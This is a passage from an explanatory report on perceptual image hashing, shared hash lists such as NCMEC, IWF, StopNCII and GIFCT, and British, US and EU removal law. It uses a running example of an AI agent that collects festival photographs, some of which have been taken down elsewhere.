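The 2024 study proposed a less demanding defense, which randomly flips some of the bits in each hash to confuse attackers. Flipping a tenth of them cut the success rate of the most effective attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But a tenth of the bits in a PDQ hash is about 26, and two PDQ hashes usually count as a match only if they differ by 31 bits or fewer. The noisy copy in Cole's example, which was 14 bits away, would be about 37 bits away and no longer match.

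### How much a non-match tells an agent

Suppose an agent visits a site where 1 picture in 10 is a restricted work. The matcher finds 75% of ordinary copies and makes so few false matches that they can be ignored. If a picture doesn't match, the chance that it is restricted falls from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%.

That is useful information. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that uploaders have successfully disguised half of the copies and that only a fifth of the restricted works are on any list the agent can consult.

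| Situation | Restricted works found | Chance that a non-matching picture is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Every work listed, no disguised copies | 75% | 2.7% |
| Every work listed, half the copies disguised | 37.5% | 6.5% |
| One work in five listed, half the copies disguised | 7.5% | 9.3% |

In the last case, the agent learns very little from checking. Evasion more than doubles the risk that remains when every work is listed, but gaps in the list increase the risk even more here, and a better hash function would not fill them.

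### Making innocent material match

The best-documented forced matches involve music, and people can cause them without knowing how fingerprinting works. *"Swifties" or Swift Suppression*, a student article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, describes police officers who play copyrighted songs while bystanders film them, so that platforms are more likely to take the videos down. The Berkman Klein Center's *Prediction from Lumen Database researchers cited by Vice* (2021) discusses a video of officers in Beverly Hills playing the Beatles. Two researchers at Lumen, a project that collects takedown requests, had predicted the tactic after noticing that platforms repeatedly removed videos of Black Lives Matter protests because of background music.

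It is less clear how often the tactic works. The magazine Reason found that every video it had mentioned was still on YouTube or Instagram, including one in which an officer says the recording can't be posted to YouTube. That sample probably overrepresents videos that stayed online, because journalists are more likely to hear about them.

The fingerprint match is correct in these cases, since the song is in the video. Suppose a phone video shows a security guard pushing someone at the festival while the band's restricted studio recording plays over the loudspeakers. An agent that drops every clip containing the recording would also drop this evidence, and anyone could cause that by playing the recording while someone films. If the agent kept track of whether the sound or the picture matched, it could mute the clip or tell the user which part was affected.

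Forcing a match between two pictures takes more skill, and Apple planned several safeguards against it. Once an account had enough matches, Apple's servers would check small versions of the pictures with a second, independent hash function, chosen to reject pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. Human reviewers would then look at the remaining pictures, so an attacker would have had to fool both functions with a picture that also looked like CSAM to a person.

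An agent could use the second hash function, but only if the list had been built with both. It would also need to run the second function where the attacker can't access it, which an agent working entirely on a user's computer can't do. Human review would help less with festival portraits, because the reviewer has no original to compare them with.

Someone who can add entries to a list doesn't need these tricks, because they can submit the fingerprint of whatever they want suppressed. Ofcom's draft rules on intimate images therefore require platforms to use lists that are secure against interference, and to try to have an entry removed if they find it doesn't show intimate image abuse. A platform can sometimes tell by looking at the matching picture. But an agent that finds a listed festival portrait can't tell from the picture whether the entry came from the woman in it or from a rival photographer.

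## What a list of fingerprints proves and who can consult it

A matcher can recognize only what somebody has put on its list, and a match is only as informative as the entry behind it. If a trained assessor graded the original picture, the match reflects that assessor's judgment, but if a stranger submitted a fingerprint from a phone, the match shows only that somebody wanted the picture blocked. In both cases, the agent sees only two codes within the threshold.

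Five shared lists matter most here:

| List | What it covers | Who adds entries | Who can check items against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's hash-sharing service | CSAM | Members with permission to write | Members with a login |
| The Internet Watch Foundation's Hash List | CSAM | The foundation's assessors | Subscribing members and users of its Image Intercept tool |
| StopNCII | Intimate images of adults | Mainly the person in the picture | Participating companies |
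| NCMEC's Take It Down | Intimate images of people under 18 | Mainly the person in the picture | Participating companies |
| The GIFCT database | Terrorist and violent extremist content | Member companies | Members that have signed an agreement |

### How an entry gets onto a list

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) *All-time hash data*, assessors view every picture and video on its hash list and grade its severity, and a separate team reviews their work. They assessed 514,831 items in 2025, about 1,400 a day, and added 317,101 new ones to the list, which held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of that year. A match is strong evidence that the listed item was illegal, but the match may still be false.

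Even these assessors can't always judge a picture by looking at it, for example when it is a close-up, is obscured, or shows an older teenager whose age is hard to estimate. In such cases the IWF uses intelligence from the British government's Child Abuse Image Database, which may show that the person pictured is a known victim under 18. A reviewer elsewhere who sees only the picture might reasonably reject a correct match. Some of the unconfirmed matches that Google reported to the European Commission could be of this kind.

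NCMEC's hash-sharing service lets members exchange entries. In its technical documentation, NCMEC defines an entry as an ID, one or more fingerprints of a file and an optional classification of the contents. An entry with several fingerprints can serve companies that use different, incompatible hash functions, such as PhotoDNA and PDQ. But because the classification is optional, a member may find a match without learning how the submitter judged the file.

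The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that grew out of an alliance of technology companies, relies on its members' judgment. GIFCT (2025) reported that its database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, covering roughly 330,000 distinct images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item has more than five hashes on average, presumably because members use different formats or hash altered copies separately.

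A member that finds terrorist material decides whether it fits GIFCT's criteria and, if so, adds a hash and labels. The criteria first covered only groups on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL, but GIFCT added attackers' own footage in 2019 and later their manifestos. About 91% of the hashes now carry a label for the type of behavior, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. A hash doesn't record who posts a video or why, and both can affect whether the video glorifies an attack.

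Members can also say whether they agree with an entry. At the end of 2024, only about 2% of the hashes had feedback of this kind. Nearly all of it was agreement, but members chose which entries to comment on, so it provides little evidence about the other 98%. For most entries, an agent would be relying on one company's judgment.

An entry can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the content. GIFCT explains that a member may delete a hash when its retention period ends and the member no longer has the original. Copies of a violent video may still be circulating, but the list no longer identifies them. An agent that finds no entry therefore can't conclude that somebody reconsidered the removal.

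StopNCII lets the person in a picture decide whether to add its hash to the list. According to its home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, users must have been adults when the picture was taken, and it must show them nude, partly nude or engaged in a sexual act. They must also still have the picture, because their own device computes the hash.

StopNCII spares people from showing an intimate picture to a stranger, but this also means nobody there can check the picture against those conditions. It also excludes anyone who has no copy to hash, such as someone whose former partner has the only one. NCMEC's Take It Down has the same strength and weakness.

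### How Ofcom tells platforms to treat an entry

Britain's new rules for intimate images address entries that nobody has checked. Ofcom's measure for platforms, ICU C14, applies to services where users share pictures or videos. It covers a service at high risk of intimate image abuse if the service mainly hosts pornography, stores and shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. It also covers large services at medium risk. The measure applies only to content that users communicate publicly.

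The procedure has six parts:

1. The platform obtains a list with hashes of a significant number of original items, and keeps it updated and secure.
2. It checks the pictures and videos it already hosts within a reasonable time. It checks new ones before British users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards.
3. The first time something matches an unverified hash, the platform reviews it.
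4. For any other match, the platform may take the content down without reviewing it, if it has enough confidence in its system. Otherwise it reviews the content.
5. If the platform finds that an entry is wrong, it takes reasonable steps to have it removed. If it finds an abusive picture that is missing from the list, it takes reasonable steps to have it added.
6. It keeps a written record of how it balanced precision and recall, what information it considered and what it changed after each review.

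The platform should use perceptual hashing, but it may fall back on cryptographic hashes for video if its list doesn't support perceptual ones. In that case, re-encoding a video would prevent a match.

Ofcom asks platforms to protect every list from unauthorized access and interference. A list with verified hashes also needs protection from "exploitation". Ofcom doesn't define the term in the measure, but one plausible worry is that somebody could use a list of confirmed images to find them.

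In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom says it wants platforms to use a database "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII, so the regulator's benchmark is a list whose operator has not seen the pictures.

#### What the first review can and cannot establish

The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), reports that about 50 respondents commented on the proposal. Some feared that unverified lists would catch pictures that are not intimate. Reviewing the first match partly addresses this concern. For example, if a prankster submits the hash of a company's logo, the first reviewer to see the logo will notice that it is not an intimate image.

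The review is less useful when the first match is a false positive. Suppose an entry comes from a real intimate picture, and the first match is a photograph of a hamburger whose hash is 20 bits away. The reviewer will reject the match but learn nothing about the entry. Ofcom accounts for this by letting a platform that views a perceptual match treat the entry as wrong only if it reasonably believes that the two hashes are identical, has seen the original picture, or has other good grounds.

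So the entry rightly stays on the list, but its first match has already been reviewed. The platform could take down the next match without anyone looking at it, even though nobody has yet seen a picture that belongs to the entry. The rule does restart when the platform changes its matcher's configuration, so a new threshold would trigger another first review.

Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review when a platform uses unverified hashes or sets its matcher to favor recall. A platform with strong evidence that its system works may review less, especially if waiting for a reviewer would leave a harmful picture online. The guidance also recommends that platforms examine pictures that the matcher missed and users reported.

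A successful first review doesn't turn an unverified hash into a verified one, because it comes after the hash has entered the database. Ofcom's definition doesn't specify who must judge the image before then. DSIT describes a hash as unverified if the database operator has not checked the image. If a platform reviews a picture, removes it and sends the hash to StopNCII, Ofcom's wording would seem to allow the hash to count as verified, but DSIT's would not.

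Reviewers also can't tell from the image whether the person pictured consented. The draft guidance describes their task as deciding whether the content is an intimate image. Evidence that the person objects has to come from the list entry or a complaint. This division of labor is reasonable only if the person pictured made the entry.

The first-match rule could require many more reviews for agents than for a platform. A platform may need only one review of a picture that 10,000 people upload. But if 10,000 people each run their own agent and each agent finds the picture once, every match is a first match, so the rule requires 10,000 reviews. The agents' developer could avoid this by pooling the results, but it would then have to collect information about what its users' agents had found.

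#### Whether the measure is in force

Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the date the intimate-image measures came into force. On 26 October, Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. By then it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from Britain. Such a block doesn't remove any pictures, so an agent running on a server in another country could still find them.

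The measures are recommendations. According to DSIT, a provider that follows them counts as complying with the legal duty behind them, and one that uses another method must show that it complies equally well. The duty is binding, and Ofcom (2026) has warned of fines of up to 10% of a company's global annual revenue.

The written record in the sixth step could help outsiders understand how platforms choose thresholds, but Ofcom's measure doesn't require platforms to publish it. An agent's developer therefore can't count on learning what distance a platform treats as a match, or how often its matches are wrong.

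### The parallel rule for search engines

An agent that gathers festival pictures is more like a search engine than a host, because it finds material on other people's sites and shows it to a user but cannot delete the original. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) contains a measure for this situation, ICS C8, which covers photographs, videos and other images that British users can encounter in or through search results.

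Most of the text for search engines is the same as for platforms, including the first review, the removal of wrong entries and the written record. The main difference is that after a match, a platform takes illegal content down, while a search engine takes "appropriate moderation action". The draft guidance on human review mentions one such action, moving a result further down the ranking. An agent can similarly leave a picture out or make it less prominent without affecting the site that hosts it.

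The measure applies only to large general search services. DSIT says it covers them whatever their individual risk level, because Ofcom concluded that intimate images could spread widely through image results. A small company's agent would not qualify, nor would a program someone runs at home. An agent that uses a large search engine may benefit indirectly, because the engine should already have checked its results. That protection ends when the agent follows a link from a result to another page.

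Timing would also be harder for an agent than for a search engine, which can check pictures as it builds its index, long before anyone searches for them. An agent often first opens a page while its user is waiting, so it would have to compute the fingerprints, consult the list and deal with any match before finishing the slide show.

The search amendments also define perceptual hash matching, and the definition excludes technology that "compares similarity through the use of machine learning". PDQ clearly meets the definition. NeuralHash is a borderline case, because it uses a neural network to make its codes but could compare them by counting differing bits. A company that wanted a neural hash because it handles cropped images better might have to defend it as an alternative to the recommended method.

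In its decisions of 16 November 2026 (*Online Safety*, 2026), Ofcom widened the range of services that should use hash matching for CSAM and made clear that this includes pornographic services with user uploads. It also recommended hash matching for terrorist content. Both changes still have to go through Parliament. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a broader range of harms. The decisions do not cover lawful pictures that their subject or author has withdrawn.

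### What an agent could consult today

Access to the lists depends on who requests it. NCMEC issues usernames and passwords on request and gives each member read-only or read-and-write access. GIFCT admits only technology companies that meet its membership conditions, such as publishing regular transparency reports and having a way to handle users' appeals. Members must also sign an information-sharing agreement before they can use the database. Governments did not have access to it, according to GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022).

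These conditions suit a company with a moderation team, but not a person running an open-source agent on a laptop, who has no appeals process or transparency report. That person can compute a PDQ hash of any picture but has no list to compare it with.

The IWF offers somewhat wider access. In 2025, 54 of its members subscribed to its hash lists. It also offers a tool that IWF's *Image Intercept* describes as hash matching for small businesses that want to detect known CSAM on their platforms. A small developer might be able to use the tool for an agent, if the IWF accepted an agent as a platform. The tool would protect the developer and its users from some of the worst material on the web, but it would not help with any other kind of removal.

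Large AI developers are better placed to use these lists. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they compare pictures users upload with hashes of known CSAM. If the same check covers pictures that an agent collects and sends to the developer's model, the agent benefits without needing access to a list. Matching is less useful for pictures a model generates, because they match only if they closely reproduce a listed picture.

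Some AI developers also belong to GIFCT. At the end of 2024, GIFCT named 24 services and companies that were using its database or preparing to, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic, TikTok, Roblox and GitHub joined the following year, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT doesn't say there whether Anthropic uses the database, and membership alone doesn't establish that it does.

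A company's access to the list also does not automatically extend to its agents. GIFCT says that the members connected to its database mainly deal with user-generated content. A company might check every video on its own platform while its agent opens videos elsewhere without checking any. Its agreement with GIFCT would determine whether it may use the list to check those videos too.

If the company did so, it would still have to decide what a match means. GIFCT does not dictate how members use hashes, and adding an entry does not trigger action on anyone else's service. One member may delete a video that another leaves up with a warning. An agent that treated every entry as a removal would be stricter than some of the companies that share the list.

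### Open codes that anyone can compute

Two open standards avoid the problem of membership. One of them, ISO 24138, published in 2024, defines the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which anyone can compute from a file without registering it. Some parts of the code work like a perceptual hash, and one is a cryptographic hash. An agent with the ISCC of the original festival photograph could use the cryptographic hash to identify the renamed file on site B, and would have a good chance of recognizing the recompressed copy on site C from the parts that work like a perceptual hash.

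The second standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), defines a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. Many sites strip such records from the files they host, so the standard lets a publisher tie a record to a fingerprint or an invisible watermark. A program that finds a stripped copy can use the fingerprint to look up the record in a database, much as Hypha hopes to do with its own archive.

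Neither standard records removals. An ISCC describes a file's content and has no place for later objections to it. A C2PA record can include the photographer's name and a list of edits, but a publisher signs it when the picture is made or changed, which is normally before anyone asks for its removal. An agent could find a valid record for the festival photograph and learn who took it, but still not know that site A had deleted it.

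Either standard could serve as part of a register. For instance, somebody could keep a database of removals keyed by ISCC. But PDQ already provides a shared way of naming pictures, which is the easier half of the problem. The agent still lacks a trustworthy statement about the picture that the name refers to.

### Obstacles to a general register

None of these lists and standards is a general register of removals. Lumen's collection of takedown requests covers many more grounds for removal than the hash lists do. But a request usually identifies material by its address or a description, so an agent that found the copy on site C would not be able to trace it to a request about site A. The registry planned under Britain's Crime and Policing Act would use fingerprints, but only for intimate images.

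The existing lists are so narrow partly because their members have to agree on what belongs there. GIFCT says its criteria select severe material on which its members largely agree, even though they define terrorism differently. Sites have no such agreement about a festival portrait. One might delete it out of courtesy, while another keeps it because the photographer has the right to publish it.

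Checking entries would be harder still. IWF assessors can usually see what makes a picture illegal, and police intelligence helps with the rest. The operator of a general register could not judge the portrait by looking at it and would have to verify who made the request. YouTube limits this problem by giving Content ID only to rightsholders it has approved, but a private person who wants one photograph removed could hardly go through that process.

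The register would also need more information than current lists hold. An NCMEC entry contains an ID, fingerprints and perhaps a classification, which is enough when the material is illegal almost everywhere. An entry for the portrait would have to state who decided on the removal, on what grounds, for which countries and for how long. Somebody would also have to update the entry if a court reversed the decision or the woman changed her mind. Without those details, an agent might apply one site's rules to the whole web.

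If any agent can query a register, harassers can also use it to test whether altered copies still match. Restricting access to approved companies makes this harder, but it shuts out the independent agents that would benefit most from a public register. Each query may also reveal something about the person using the agent.

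## What the law counts as a copy of removed material

An entry for the festival photograph in a general register would have to specify which other pictures it covers. Existing removal laws differ widely in what they cover. A US copyright notice covers material at a particular location, while a European court can order a host to take down posts that merely convey the same message. None of these laws specifies how close two pictures' fingerprints must be for a removal to cover both.

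### Copyright notices point to a location

The photographer's notice to site A often has to list specific web addresses, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. If the picture reappears on site A, it may be what the Office calls a "different instance" of infringing material, in which case the photographer has to send another notice.

Site A has no duty to look for the second copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that the statute does not require a service to monitor for infringement. Acting on a notice is also voluntary, but a service that ignores one risks losing its protection from damages for what its users upload.

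The system needs no rule for comparing pictures because the photographer compares them. The recompressed copy on site C, the crop and the screenshot may well all infringe copyright, but the photographer has to find and report each one.

A removal of this kind can also be temporary. If the uploader formally disputes the notice, the site must restore the picture after 10 to 14 business days, unless the photographer tells the site that they have gone to court. An agent that saved the picture's fingerprint at removal could keep suppressing the picture long after site A had restored it.

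### "Known identical copies" in the Take It Down Act

If the photograph is intimate, the woman can use the Take It Down Act, whose removal rules the FTC has enforced since 19 May 2026. The 48-hour removal duty also covers "known identical copies", but the Act doesn't define that phrase.

On the narrowest reading, "identical" means the same bytes. A cryptographic hash would then find every copy the law covers, including the renamed file on site B, but anyone could avoid the rule by re-saving the picture. On a looser reading, two pictures are identical if a person can't tell them apart, so the recompressed copy on site C would also count. The crop on site D would be hard to call identical on either reading.

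The official documents don't settle how exact a copy must be. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on the bill, *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), refers to "known copies" in its summary but includes the word "identical" in its section-by-section analysis. The FTC tells platforms to find "duplicate photos or videos" and then uses the Act's wording. The looser reading fits the law's purpose better, since many apps recompress pictures automatically and a byte-for-byte rule would miss copies that nobody had tried to disguise. But a company facing a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation could reasonably argue that "identical" ordinarily means exactly the same.

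"Known" is harder to interpret, because a platform that already knows where a copy is has nothing left to identify. The word might limit the duty to copies the platform has come across, such as through other complaints, or it might describe the picture, so that after one report the platform must search for every copy of it. The FTC's guidance is closer to the second reading, because it says that people don't need to report duplicates and that platforms "must find and remove" them. The FTC enforces the rule, so its reading matters in practice, but a court could still read the Act differently.

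The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear. It advises platforms to consider whether their tools are good enough, and mentions perceptual hashing as a way to detect altered copies. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, the law firm WilmerHale recommends keeping a record of each search for duplicates. A platform that used only cryptographic hashes could show some effort, but might have to explain why it hadn't also used a free perceptual hash such as PDQ.

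The Act also ties the search to a request and a 48-hour deadline. If someone uploads the same file a month later, the text doesn't clearly require site A to catch it without a new request. On this point, the FTC only asks platforms to "consider" using hashes to stop a removed picture from reappearing. Sharing those hashes, which could extend a removal from site A to site C, is also voluntary.

Platforms nevertheless have a reason to choose a loose threshold. A missed copy could lead to a penalty, while the Act protects platforms from liability when they remove material in good faith, even if it later proves lawful. This protection may not cover every false positive, because it applies to material that somebody claims is NCII, where the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent. A photograph of a hamburger that happened to match an intimate picture would not obviously qualify.

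Early enforcement has not clarified how similar a copy must be to count. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies on 20 May 2026 but, according to Orrick, did not formally determine that any of them had broken the law.

### "Equivalent" posts in European law

European courts can order the removal of more than identical copies. The leading case began when a Facebook user shared an article with a comment about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. *Obligations to remove content*, a note by the law firm RPC, recounts that an Austrian court found the comment defamatory. In December 2016 the Vienna Commercial Court ordered Facebook to stop showing photographs of her with the same or "equivalent" text. A higher court upheld the order but required Facebook to act on equivalent posts only once it had been told about them.

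The case then reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's press release, *EU law does not preclude a host provider such as Facebook* (2019), national courts may order a host to remove identical comments and, in certain circumstances, equivalent ones. An equivalent post must convey an essentially unchanged message and contain the elements that the order specifies. The operative part of *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited* adds that differences in wording must not require the host to make an "independent assessment" of the post. EUbusiness, a news service, says this condition lets the host rely on automated search tools.

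These conditions are in tension. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) quotes the Court's explanation that illegality comes from "the message conveyed" rather than from particular words in a particular combination. Critics answer that only a person can interpret a message. Software can easily search for a name and a few listed phrases, but a newspaper reporting on the case might print the same phrases without endorsing them. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalence "a vague concept", while others welcomed a ruling that did not require hosts to search all content.

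That last point reflects a long-standing EU rule that governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what users post. Stanford CIS (2019), a center for internet law, notes that supporters of filters had long argued that courts could still order a search for specific content, and that the ruling now supports them. Fingerprint matching fits the idea of a specific search fairly well because the host looks only for listed items, but it has to fingerprint everything users upload to find them.

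An image hash can't reliably identify what the Austrian order covered, because the order applied to photographs of the politician together with certain text. Hash matching would flag a lawful post that used the same photograph and miss a different photograph with the same insult. Suppose a harasser posts the festival photograph with a false accusation, and a court bans that post and equivalent ones. The ban could cover the next frame on site F if that frame carried the same accusation, but it would not cover the original photograph on the festival's website. To apply the ban, an agent would need the text of the order as well as a hash.

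The Court also held that EU law does not prevent such an order from applying worldwide, within the limits of international law.

### Delisting separates a name from a page

European data protection law lets people ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. Other search terms can still lead to the linked pages.

The user in the running example asked for pictures of the festival, so delisting site C from searches for the woman's name would not affect the agent's search. It would matter if another user asked the agent to find everything about her by name. Even then, the result could depend on where the agent ran its search. Reed Smith contrasts the worldwide orders allowed in the Facebook case with a ruling from the same year that Google did not have to delist results globally. An agent on an American server might therefore receive a link that a search from Paris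 would leave out.

A court can also require a name to be removed from the page itself. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that requiring a Belgian newspaper to anonymize a 1994 article in its online archive did not violate free expression. The article named a driver responsible for a fatal accident, and the rest of it could stay. A text fingerprint that tolerates small changes would probably match the two versions, even though only the old one contains the name that had to be removed.

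### Russmedia and copies that have already spread

The case closest to the festival story is Russmedia, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 2 December 2025. In 2018, according to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, the marketplace's owner, deleted it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had copied it, and those copies stayed online.

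The Court held that Russmedia was a *controller* of the woman's personal data, meaning that it helped decide why and how the data were used. For advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, a marketplace in this position has four duties:

1. It must identify these advertisements before publishing them.
2. It must check whether the advertiser is the person they describe.
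3. If not, it must refuse to publish unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies.
4. It must take security measures to prevent other sites from copying the advertisements and publishing them unlawfully.

The fourth duty is to take precautions against copying before it happens. The Court did not make Russmedia responsible for deleting the advertisement from other people's sites, and the appearance of a copy does not prove that a marketplace's precautions were inadequate. In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, the legal scholar Lorna Woods (2025) explains that the judgment expects sites to prevent scraping as far as possible but does not make them strictly liable, and that it is still unclear which technical measures would be enough. These measures may block an agent's request, so a blocked request does not mean that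 anyone has removed the page.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately covers copies that have already spread. A controller that has published personal data and must erase it has to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants copies and links erased. If this rule applied to site A, it might have to alert site C. The rule doesn't specify a fingerprint or a shared list, though either could help.

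The checks before publication are for sensitive data about someone who has not consented, so they also don't depend on finding a copy. The frame on site F would count just as much as the original. Fingerprints can't establish whether an advertisement contains such data. Woods contrasts this more open-ended search with a search for known CSAM images, which might count as specific monitoring. The Court said that the new duties were not general monitoring but didn't explain why.

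An ordinary festival portrait would normally fall outside these duties. In Russmedia, the claim about the woman's sex life made the data sensitive even though it was false, and nothing suggests the photographs were intimate. Woods considers intimate images shared without consent to be clearly sensitive. She also points out many other services have terms and business models like those the Court relied on. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) observes that the judgment allows both a broad and a narrow reading, and that different groups have already adopted different readings. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

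### The five versions under each rule

Sites B to F are separate from site A, so an American request to site A creates no duty for them. The table instead compares how the rules would apply if someone posted all five versions on site A after site A had dealt with the original. Each row is also based on the hypothetical facts needed for its rule to apply.

| Rule and assumed facts | B: same file | C: recompressed | D: crop | E: captioned screenshot | F: next frame |
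|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright notice that gives only the original's address | No | No | No | No | No |
| Take It Down Act request for an intimate picture | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| European order against a photograph with a false accusation, and equivalent posts | If the accusation is there | If the accusation is there | If the article makes the accusation | If the caption makes the accusation | If the order covers other photographs of her |
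| Delisting of particular links from searches for her name | If the link is on the list | If the link is on the list | If the link is on the list | If the link is on the list | If the link is on the list |
| Russmedia checks on a stranger's advertisement with sensitive data about her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means only that the original request or order doesn't cover that version. The woman or the photographer could still make a new request. If the crop shows only her head and shoulders, it may no longer be an intimate picture under the Take It Down Act.

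A perceptual hash is most useful for the second row, where the law is worded in terms of how alike two pictures are. Even there, a PDQ distance of 31 has no legal status. To apply the other rules, the agent would need an address, the words around the picture, or information about what the picture reveals and whether its subject consented.

### Who has to obey

The Take It Down Act's removal duty applies to "covered platforms", which are websites, online services and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for user-generated content or regularly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery as part of their business. The Act doesn't mention AI agents, and it excludes email, broadband providers and most services that consist mainly of content the provider has selected.

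An agent that gathers pictures for one person's slide show is not a forum, so its developer probably has no removal duty under the Act. That could change if the developer also ran a public gallery where users shared their slide shows. WilmerHale warns that coverage is likely to depend on the facts, and that a business can face risk even if it doesn't look like a traditional social media company.

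The Act's criminal provisions are separate from its platform rules and apply to any person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. They make it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable adult in certain circumstances. For a real picture, the crime requires that the publisher knew or should have known that the person shown expected privacy, and that publication was meant to harm that person or did. The picture must also not show something the person voluntarily exposed in public, or a matter of public concern.

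This offense applies to the people behind an agent, since software can't be imprisoned. An agent that only opens or summarizes a page publishes nothing. If an agent posts a slide show that contains an intimate picture, a user who didn't know the picture was there could argue that they did not publish it knowingly. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had reported a match with a StopNCII entry and the user had told it to continue. Checking for matches can therefore change a user's legal position even when no law requires the check.

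US copyright law limits the liability of services that transmit, cache, host or link to material. A developer that stores users' slide shows or runs a search tool might qualify for this protection, and would then have a reason to act on notices it receives. A notice sent to site A doesn't require the developer to do anything, but the agent's user could still infringe copyright by reposting the photograph, unless an exception or license allows it.

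The Austrian order was addressed to Facebook as a host, and the ruling on equivalent content concerns hosts. Delisting duties fall on search engines, and Britain's hash-matching measures cover platforms and large search services. In Russmedia, the Court repeated its view that a search engine plays a decisive role in spreading personal data because it makes the data publicly available in an organized form. An agent that compiles everything it can find under a woman's name does something similar, but for a single user. None of these rulings settles whether the agent's developer has a search engine's duties.

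The GDPR's definition of a controller is the most likely to include an agent's developer. It covers any person or organization that helps determine the purposes and means of using personal data. Joint controllers need not make their decisions together or all have access to the data. The user chooses to collect festival pictures and the developer designs how the agent does it, so both might be controllers. The GDPR's exemption for personal and household activities would probably cover a user who makes a slide show only for family, but probably not one who posts it on the open web.

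A developer's terms of service could affect whether it counts as a controller. Russmedia's terms let it reuse, modify and pass on whatever advertisers posted, and the Court treated this as evidence that Russmedia published the data for its own purposes. A developer that reserves the right to keep and reuse the pictures its agents collect would be in a similar position, while one that handles them only on the user's instructions would have a better argument that it is not a controller. No ruling about agents directly supports either conclusion.

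### What remains voluntary

If site A deleted an ordinary portrait as a courtesy, none of these removal rules requires an agent to leave out the copy on site C. The agent's developer could still program it to skip recompressed copies, to skip crops as well, or to ask the user. The developer could also extend a delisting to searches for the festival, which the law does not require. Using StopNCII's list would also be voluntary, if StopNCII gave the developer access.

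Such a developer would not automatically have the immunity that the Take It Down Act gives covered platforms for good-faith removals. The lack of immunity hardly matters if the agent leaves a picture out of a slide show, but it could matter if the agent deleted a file from the user's own storage because of a false match.

The agent should also tell its user whether it is following a legal duty or making a choice. It may be true that "Site A removed a picture that appears to match this one" even if the law allows the agent to use the picture.

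## When a correct match is still a lawful or permitted use

A copy can match a restricted work exactly and still be lawful. Whether someone may use it depends on who they are, their purpose, their country and whether they have permission, and a fingerprint contains none of that information.

Suppose the band has had its studio recording taken down from site A, where a fan uploaded it without permission. The agent then comes across the same recording in four other places:

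- the festival's official highlights video, whose producers paid for a license
- a critic's review that plays twelve seconds of the chorus
- a comedian's video that keeps the backing track but replaces the words
- a newspaper's archive, which preserves the phone video of the security guard, with the recording playing in the background

An audio matcher could correctly recognize the recording in all four videos. If the agent treated every match as a removal, it would suppress videos that the band may have no right or wish to suppress.

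### Licenses, quotations, parodies and evidence

The license for the highlights video is a private contract, so it cannot be detected from the audio. YouTube says it cannot determine whether an uploader has a valid license. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, explains in a white paper that Content ID compares uploads with everything in its database regardless of private deals, so music that a video maker has paid for still triggers a claim. Even owners can lose track of their licenses. YouTube gives the example of a film producer who asked it to remove a film that the producer's own distributor had licensed to YouTube.

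A reference file can also include material that belongs to someone else. If a talk show plays a clip from a guest's new film and the broadcaster submits the whole episode to Content ID, the system may claim the filmmaker's official upload. Something similar happened to people who posted videos of the game *Beat Saber*, which *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon* had featured. Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019) describes hundreds of takedowns in which the system correctly matched the footage, but neither the game's developers nor the broadcaster, NBC, had wanted the videos removed.

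A critic needs to play some of a song to discuss it, and both American and European law allow this within limits. In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a panel discussion about how experts compare songs in copyright cases. The panelists played parts of the songs at issue in the "Blurred Lines" lawsuit, and Content ID flagged the video. According to EFF, the school's specialists were certain that the video was lawful but couldn't work out whether the school could lose its channel if it challenged the claims to the end. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

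EFF also reports that reviewers pick the shortest excerpt instead of the one that best illustrates their point, because a longer one is more likely to trigger a claim. A filter can therefore change a lawful review before anyone claims it.

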